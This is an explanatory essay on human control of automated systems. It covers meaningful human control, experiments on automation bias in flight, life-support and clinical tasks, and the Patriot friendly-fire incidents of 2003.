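# Human control of automated systems: the willingness to question a system and the organisational culture behind it

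## What human control requires beyond the controls themselves

Human control of an automated system means that people can understand what the system does, change or stop it, and answer for the result. An automated system is a machine or program, with or without machine learning, that makes or carries out decisions a person would otherwise make, such as an air-defence battery, an autopilot, software that sorts benefit claims, or an AI model that writes and runs code. The operator is the person who works with or watches the system and is responsible for stepping in when it errs.

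An operator with a working stop button may still not control the system. She also has to see that something is wrong, trust her own judgement enough to act against the system's assessment, and believe that acting won't leave her worse off than keeping quiet. If she can't stop the system herself, someone above her has to listen. Patriot air-defence crews had the controls but lacked these other conditions when they shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. Weapons campaigners, philosophers and safety engineers have all worked on this problem, using terms that overlap but don't quite match.

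### Supervisory control

Engineers call the operator's role supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Of these, the stop button helps only with intervening.

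Automation leaves people with work that is harder than it looks. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described an operator who monitors the system and, if something goes wrong, either calls a more experienced colleague or takes over. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, and an operator who rarely does the work by hand gets little practice at either. Bainbridge complained that designers can leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks and give little thought to supporting them.

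Her best-known irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. Monitoring needs skill too, because a person who doesn't know the underlying task wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the machine to a talented assistant. Before helping, the supervisor must estimate the state of the system and decide whether it needs any human skill. Operators therefore have to do a good deal of thinking before they intervene, and a control panel can't do it for them.

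Sometimes real-time supervision can't work, however good the operator is. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give several reasons: an enemy may cut communications, a point-defence weapon may have to respond faster than a person can, one person may have too many systems to watch, or there may be more information than anyone can process. Control then has to come earlier, from whoever sets the limits on where, when and how the system may act and when it must abort. The commander who set those limits the day before may have more control than the person at the console.

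### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* says the phrase first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a report by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36. The report criticised an inconsistency in British policy. The government had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the system could assess targets properly.

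Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any mission parameters. If setting parameters were enough, the promise would rule out nothing. The organisation therefore asked for more, and asked for it in each individual attack:

- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested this object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
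- A person must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

Later that year Article 36 asked diplomats in Geneva, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't exercise control in any substantive sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how armed forces use weapons today and arrived at a similar list. They called for informed, conscious decisions and enough information to judge the lawfulness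 of an action, and added a tested weapon and properly trained operators.

None of this settled what "meaningful human control" means. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that people had begun to use the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so it might refer to weapon systems in general or only to their critical functions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published an argument that the idea always concerned processes and rules that humans create and govern, and never required a person to pull the trigger for each shot. On that reading, a well-run institution could keep control of a weapon that nobody fires by hand. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper, still calls the concept vague and contested in law.

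Two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), present the most developed theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person can influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter morally, or can lack the information to use the influence they have. Their account adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two conditions.

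Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system, people and machine together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, including when circumstances change. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the system must register children when they are there, not register them when they aren't, and change its behaviour accordingly. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. They cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between controller and machine. A car with excellent steering may still behave in ways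 that don't follow its driver's reasons.

Tracing, the other condition, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail to meet this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers know the system's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the system because they lack training or experience with it.

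They add that tracing requires people in the chain who are "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes", not just someone to blame afterwards. Operators also have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. Meeting these demands requires designing the machine and its surroundings, as well as social and institutional practices, including training, licensing and research into whether people are able and motivated to do their part in practice.

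This theory comes closest to the subject but has gaps. Tracing requires only one person who understands, possibly a designer far from the scene, so a system could meet this condition while the operator on shift understands rather little. Tracking can also follow bad reasons. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they consider control necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. For the operator, the theory mostly sets a requirement. Experiments and case studies are needed to show whether people are in fact motivated to intervene, and what motivates them.

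### Staffing, training and responsibility

The concept of meaningful human control has since spread from weapons to driving and healthcare. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews this spread and says there is still no clear way to put the concept into practice. He also criticises a framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only human it includes. Designers, regulators and society also influence a system, though less directly, and control is shared among all of them.

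Military researchers have tried to make the idea testable. Boardman and McNeish work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on a four-year NATO research group, though their paper does not state British policy. They discuss "nominal" human control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to absorb blame, while that person has little or no real agency. Against this they set six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

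- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system's state and of the reasons behind its recommendations
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The list improves on "in the loop" because an evaluator can at least try to measure each item. But when the NATO group drafted sample engineering requirements from it, they left thresholds such as "[sufficient time]" and "[sufficient freedom of choice]" blank for each project to fill in. All six items describe what the operator has or knows, and none covers whether operators would be willing to use their freedom of choice against a superior's wishes, or what happens after an objection. Boardman and McNeish address those matters in a separate list of measures across a system's life, which includes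 training for everyone involved in deployment and use, clear lines of accountability, an organisational culture that supports responsibility, and ways to report mistakes and losses of control.

Johnsen and Park (2025), who come from industrial safety in Norway, include the organisation in their definition of meaningful human control. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, they define it as the ability of a system made up of "humans, technology and organization" to be controlled by humans, within human abilities and limits, so as to avoid accidents. They prefer "meaningful human control" to "human oversight", the wording of the EU's AI Act, because it covers the staffing, responsibilities and work processes around the operator.

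Among other things, Johnsen and Park recommend that managers assess boredom as well as overload, eliminate or reduce safety-critical work at night and during shift handovers, and base training on an analysis of the critical tasks. They also say that responsibility must not be lost along a chain of suppliers. Under the "see-to" duty in Norwegian offshore regulation, for example, the company that runs an installation must make sure that its contractors manage their risks. Johnsen and Park base their recommendations on a literature review, expert interviews and accident cases. They didn't compare organisations that follow the advice with organisations that don't, so the recommendations are informed professional judgement, and we can't tell how much each one contributes.

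### Terms for trust, speech and blame

A few terms from psychology and safety research help explain what the control literature covers only briefly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists automation bias, scarce information and short decision times as reasons why merely placing an operator "in the kill chain" is too loose a test of meaningful human control.

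Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit errors or disagree without anyone punishing or humiliating them. Because it is a property of the group, even a confident person can learn to keep quiet in an unsafe team.

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk in its daily work. Kirwan (2024), in the preprint *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, says that writers usually trace the idea to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which showed that the prevailing culture at a plant could defeat its procedures. European aviation took up the idea later, after a runway collision at Milan Linate in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002. Until then, the industry had relied on training, good cockpit design and standard procedures. Kirwan draws the lesson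 that a formal safety management system supplies competence and safety culture supplies the motivation to use it. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by "capable and motivated", though Kirwan draws on accident history rather than moral philosophy.

Just culture is a narrower rule about punishment. Under the EU aviation regulation that Johnsen and Park quote, front-line staff are not punished for actions or omissions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. An organisation can write such a rule quickly, but the rule won't change what staff report until they believe it.

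### The chain from a wrong output to a correction

It helps to put these conditions in the order in which an operator meets them. Suppose that a system has produced a wrong output. For human control to correct it:

1. The operator notices the output, or some sign that deserves a second look.
2. The operator judges that the output is wrong.
3. The operator acts, either by an override (replacing, stopping or refusing the output) or by a challenge (telling a colleague or superior that it may be wrong).
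4. The organisation responds in time, by letting the override stand or by acting on the challenge.

Automation bias weakens noticing and judging. Fear of blame mostly weakens acting. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of a correction is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(correction) = P(notices) × P(judges wrong | notices) × P(acts | notices and judges wrong) × P(organisation responds | notices, judges wrong and acts)

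Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator notices 80% of wrong outputs, recognises 70% of those as wrong and acts on 60% of the ones recognised, and that the organisation corrects 90% of the ones acted on. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.30, so about 70 of every 100 wrong outputs go uncorrected even though none of the individual rates looks terrible.

| Invented case | Notices | Judges wrong | Acts | Organisation responds | Correction |
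|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Better noticing | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | about 0.36 |
| More willingness to act | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 0.45 |

In this example, even perfect noticing would raise the total only to about 0.38, because the other three links limit it. The weakest link has the most room for improvement, but it isn't necessarily the best place to spend money. The product doesn't include costs, and a small gain in noticing may be much cheaper than a large gain in candour.

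The formula keeps the conditions separate, but it simplifies a lot, for example by including only one operator. If a second reviewer worked independently and had the same 0.30 chance of producing a correction, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 0.51. Two reviewers who share a display, a training course and a boss will tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure would usually be lower.

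The links also affect one another over time. If managers ignore reports, people stop making them and may eventually stop looking very hard, so a poor response makes noticing and acting less likely later. Raising one number while holding the others fixed is another simplification. A more sensitive alarm may improve noticing but make judging less reliable, because it may show the operator fainter signs that are harder to interpret.

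The formula's product doesn't include correct outputs, so an operator who rejected everything would score perfectly on the first three links while making the system useless, or dangerous where its correct outputs protect people. The formula also doesn't count errors prevented by removing their cause, which is usually what safety engineers try first. The ranking of controls that Johnsen and Park use puts eliminating the hazard at the top, and training and procedures fourth out of five.

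## Whether operators notice and doubt a wrong output

Psychologists began running experiments on the first two links, noticing and judging, in the 1990s. Much of the early work came from Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, who studied how people use an automated aid that is usually right. They distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the aid fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. In a commission error, the aid recommends something wrong and the person does it, either without checking other information or despite contradictory information.

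These labels describe the mistake but not its cause. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because software recommended it may never have looked at the patient's chart, or she may have read it, seen that it conflicted with the recommendation and trusted the software more. Telling her to read the chart would help only in the first case.

### What a mostly reliable aid does to attention

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simplified flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but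 that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the events weren't hard to see. The aid also gave six wrong directions. The students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or the map.

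The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students who worked alone. But a manager who looked only at total accuracy would miss that the errors had shifted to the events where the person was supposed to be the safeguard.

The students underrated the aid and still didn't check enough. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much trust in the aid doesn't explain very well why they checked too little. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlation was about 0.4 for omission errors and higher for commission errors. The students answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

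These were students working for course credit, with nothing at stake, but professional pilots have shown a similar pattern. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on the aircraft. Accurate aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions. With inaccurate aids, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

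There is a fairly innocent reason why people stop checking. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem is present in 2% of cases and that an aid catches 94% of problems and never raises a false alarm. When the aid is silent, the chance that it has missed something is

0.02 × 0.06 / (0.02 × 0.06 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0012,

or about one case in 800. An operator who checks every silent case will almost never find anything, and the checking takes time from other work. Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" for this sort of reason. It suggests that the cause is already known, and it leads organisations to reach for training or new procedures, which don't address all the mechanisms involved.

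### Not looking, not taking in, and deferring

Skitka studied whether people who follow bad advice have overlooked the contrary evidence or discounted it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied across these choices, as did the distance to the nearest airport.

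Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Some students favoured the computer and others the gauges, but as a group they picked whichever source was more reliable. Because people who had both readings in front of them showed no general preference for the computer, Skitka concluded that commission errors mostly come from not checking.

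That conclusion goes a bit beyond the evidence. The students had both readings and the exact odds, which operators normally have to find for themselves, and they only had to say what they would do. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a cockpit study in which pilots said beforehand that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator.

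In a study by Manzey and colleagues, participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden, and clicking on one revealed it for ten seconds. The log therefore showed exactly which readings each person had opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 18 of 56 engineering students followed the aid the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis. Only seven of the 18 had skipped necessary readings. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly conflicted with the diagnosis. Students who caught the error had slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual.

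The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, asked what was going on in such cases. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six hadn't opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them but couldn't report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower.
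- One reported the contradictory readings accurately, had followed the aid anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

Almost all of the eleven people who followed bad advice in this laboratory had failed to take in the evidence against it. Only one noticed the conflict and deferred to the machine. The group was very small. The students also worked alone, with no superior who expected them to agree with the machine, so deference is probably more common in real organisations.

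An organisation that audits its reviewers by their clicks would miss people like the four students who looked without taking anything in, because a log would show that they had opened every relevant reading before signing off.

### Warnings, instructions and experience of failure

Skitka tested an obvious remedy, telling people to check, with 144 students on the same flight task. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directions. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. The third group also had to verify, but first learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it produces and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every direction.

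| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias, plus "you must verify" | 2.59 |

The explanation made a statistically significant difference, but the order to verify and the on-screen prompt did not. This casts doubt on the many procedures that consist of a line in a manual and a reminder on the display. Even the best group followed more than four in ten of the wrong directions.

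None of these measures reduced omission errors, probably because a wrong direction gives the person something to check, whereas a missed event gives no cue. To catch one, the students had to keep scanning the gauges while they worked the joystick. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Giving operators less to do at once may therefore help more with missed events than further instruction would, though Skitka's experiment didn't test that.

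Experiencing a failure looks more promising than being warned about one. In the second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid misdiagnose the first fault for half of the students. For everyone, it then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before failing at the end of the session. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

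Among the students who worked through all twenty correct diagnoses, an early failure sharply reduced reported trust, which took most of the session to recover. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a correct diagnosis, against 92.0% for those who hadn't. The failure seems to have taught them a habit of checking that lasted after their trust had recovered.

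An earlier study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) supports the same conclusion. As Manzey and colleagues summarise it, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced a failure, for example in training, were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. In a related study from the same group, 75% followed a wrong diagnosis, so neither percentage can be taken as the natural rate of automation bias.

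The failure experiments have several limitations. The difference between two and nine people is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, and a few people acting differently would have changed the result. The early failure also happened on the same day as the final one, whereas operators work with a system for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions compress effects that normally take months or years to develop. Both failures the students faced were also wrong diagnoses, and someone who has learned to question a diagnosis may still not check for a missing alarm.

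I would put failure exposure ahead of warnings and orders on this evidence, but

 the experiments leave open how often people would need a fresh failure to keep the habit. Stein reads the research on aviation training the same way: exposing pilots to deliberate failures reduces the bias more than telling them that failures are possible, and doesn't eliminate it.

### Answering for the result

Another common response is to make a named person accountable for the decision. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This suggests that what people are accountable for matters, since accountability for accuracy gives them a reason to check.

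The result only partly carried over to professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots through simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they had been in. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among students and commercial pilots.

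Stein writes that internalised accountability "reduced" both kinds of error, but the study of pilots can't establish cause. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to say that they feel responsible. It's also possible that professional pilots already feel so accountable for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. Either way, an organisation can't assume that naming someone as responsible for a decision will produce the sense of responsibility that went with better checking.

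### A second person

Many organisations add a second reviewer. Skitka's experiment with 144 students also tested this arrangement, by comparing 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and had two-digit multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

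The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If the two members of a pair had each missed 31% of events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the crew study, links automation bias to people's general tendency to do whatever takes the least mental effort. Working with a partner can strengthen that tendency. Skitka cites older research on social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they share it with others.

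The co-pilot in the experiment was busy with arithmetic and couldn't press the buttons, so the result doesn't show that second reviewers are useless. Skitka didn't test a reviewer with separate evidence, enough time and the power to intervene, who would be in a much better position. A companion study with professional pilots found that the errors persisted in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

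### Clinicians and wrong AI advice

Most recent experiments of this kind come from medicine, where researchers can give clinicians deliberately wrong advice about invented patients. Stein describes a randomised study across 13 US states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. In another study, residents' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when they used a deliberately inaccurate system.

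Despite these figures, AI advice may do more good than harm, depending on how often it is wrong. In a trial of chest-pain triage that Stein also cites, help from the language model GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But the experiments do show that clinicians who could have reached the right answer sometimes abandon it. Across several studies, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

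In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues used a more realistic setting and got a more encouraging result. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians first recorded their chosen doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, could revise their doses, and said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended treatment automatically.

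The researchers wrote all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved extreme under- or overdosing. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping it. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior would most likely have rejected the advice, which is reasonable if a senior is available and listens.

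Several features of the study made the error easier to catch than it would be on a busy ward. The physicians had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers also asked them directly each time whether they would stop the treatment, which helped them notice the problem. The 83% therefore mostly measures how often physicians judge advice correctly once someone has drawn their attention to it.

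Setting a dose beforehand may also have helped, because it gave each physician something to compare with the machine's recommendation. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians are consistent with this. They made 37% more fixations on the AI screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but they didn't go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient more often, perhaps because they already knew what they thought. The study had no group that saw the AI's advice first, so we can't tell how much this order of work contributed. It is easy to try, though, and it addresses the failure in the life-support experiments, where people opened independent readings, which took one click, without really using them.

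Explanations did not reliably help people catch wrong advice. The AI screen offered four kinds, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation, but physicians looked at them no more when the advice was unsafe. In the 13-state study, accuracy with biased advice and an explanation was still 9.1 points below the baseline, statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with biased advice alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found more mixed results. Many of the studies reported that explanations improved understanding and accuracy, while others found that some formats increased mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much.

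Before seeing any AI advice, 40% of physicians asked for a second opinion, and this rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior staff only if they can reach a senior colleague. The nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. These failed in 95% of cases, but two junior physicians who had decided to stop the treatment let it go ahead. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, but a colleague can evidently weaken a correct doubt as well as support it.

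A high rate of overrides doesn't prove good judgement, since physicians in this experiment also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. One third of all recommendations were unsafe, and about six in ten stops were of unsafe advice. If only 5% were unsafe and physicians stopped each kind at the same rate as before, only about one stop in eight would be of unsafe advice, and a hospital might start to see its most vigilant doctors as a nuisance. Some stops of safe advice wouldn't be mistakes, though, because nobody knows the ideal dose for each sepsis patient and the physicians' own choices varied widely.

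Conversational AI may add a different problem. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" in February 2026 to describe a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". In the flight and life-support tasks, the gauges and readings were separate from the aid's advice. Someone who asks a chatbot to think a problem through may never form a judgement of her own to compare with the answer or set aside in its favour. If this happens often at work, it strengthens the case for asking people to record a provisional answer before they see the machine's, but we can't tell from the definition alone how often it does.

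It is also unclear how these effects develop over months of ordinary work. Strong and colleagues found that most healthcare studies used short-term measures of task performance, and that few tested accountability or patient safety empirically. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports. Self-reports call for caution because, in the life-support experiment, the students' reported trust recovered after an early failure while their checking stayed high. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether its staff still check an AI's advice by asking how much they trust it.

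## How training and command teach trust or doubt: Patriot and Aegis

Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, soldiers form their view of a machine over months or years, from instructors, manuals, exercises and commanders. The US Army taught operators of its Patriot air-defence system to trust it too much. The case is unusually well documented, partly because John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and wrote about it repeatedly.

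### Two ways of firing

Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, which was a reasonable choice for a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984,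 it told units not to use that mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind about automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. The number of Scuds it destroyed is disputed, and Hawley doesn't take a side. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance to crews, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

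### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

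Several failures had combined to produce that display:

- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave the airmen no warning of it.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the airspace.
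- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The crew could still have waited, and the RAF board of inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was heading for them, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

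It isn't clear how long they had. The ministry says about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says under ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) A minute might have been enough for a radio call to the neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would hardly have allowed more than accepting or rejecting the classification.

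The ministry's summary describes the crew launching the missile but omits the firing mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person's consent therefore didn't guarantee an independent judgement of the target.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The crew had followed the rules, so preventing another such accident meant examining the rules and the training.

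### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units tried to restore some human judgement. They left the system in automatic mode but set their launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

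The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired at the false track. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile but found White's aircraft, and White was killed.

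Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The safeguard relied on everyone remembering that "ready" now amounted to "fire". It also had no intermediate setting. The director wanted to keep his options open, but the only order that seemed to let him do so started the engagement.

An Army board of inquiry recommended that he receive a reprimand from a general for not terminating the engagement after the launch, because it judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. Hawley believed that both crews did what they had learned to do, consistent with what their commanders expected and with a widespread but inaccurate belief that Patriot was reliable. He also doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

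According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures. Hawley may be right about where the crews' habits came from, but training can't explain everything if they also broke the procedures. Ricks's (2004) *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. The public summary gave no details of the violations, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

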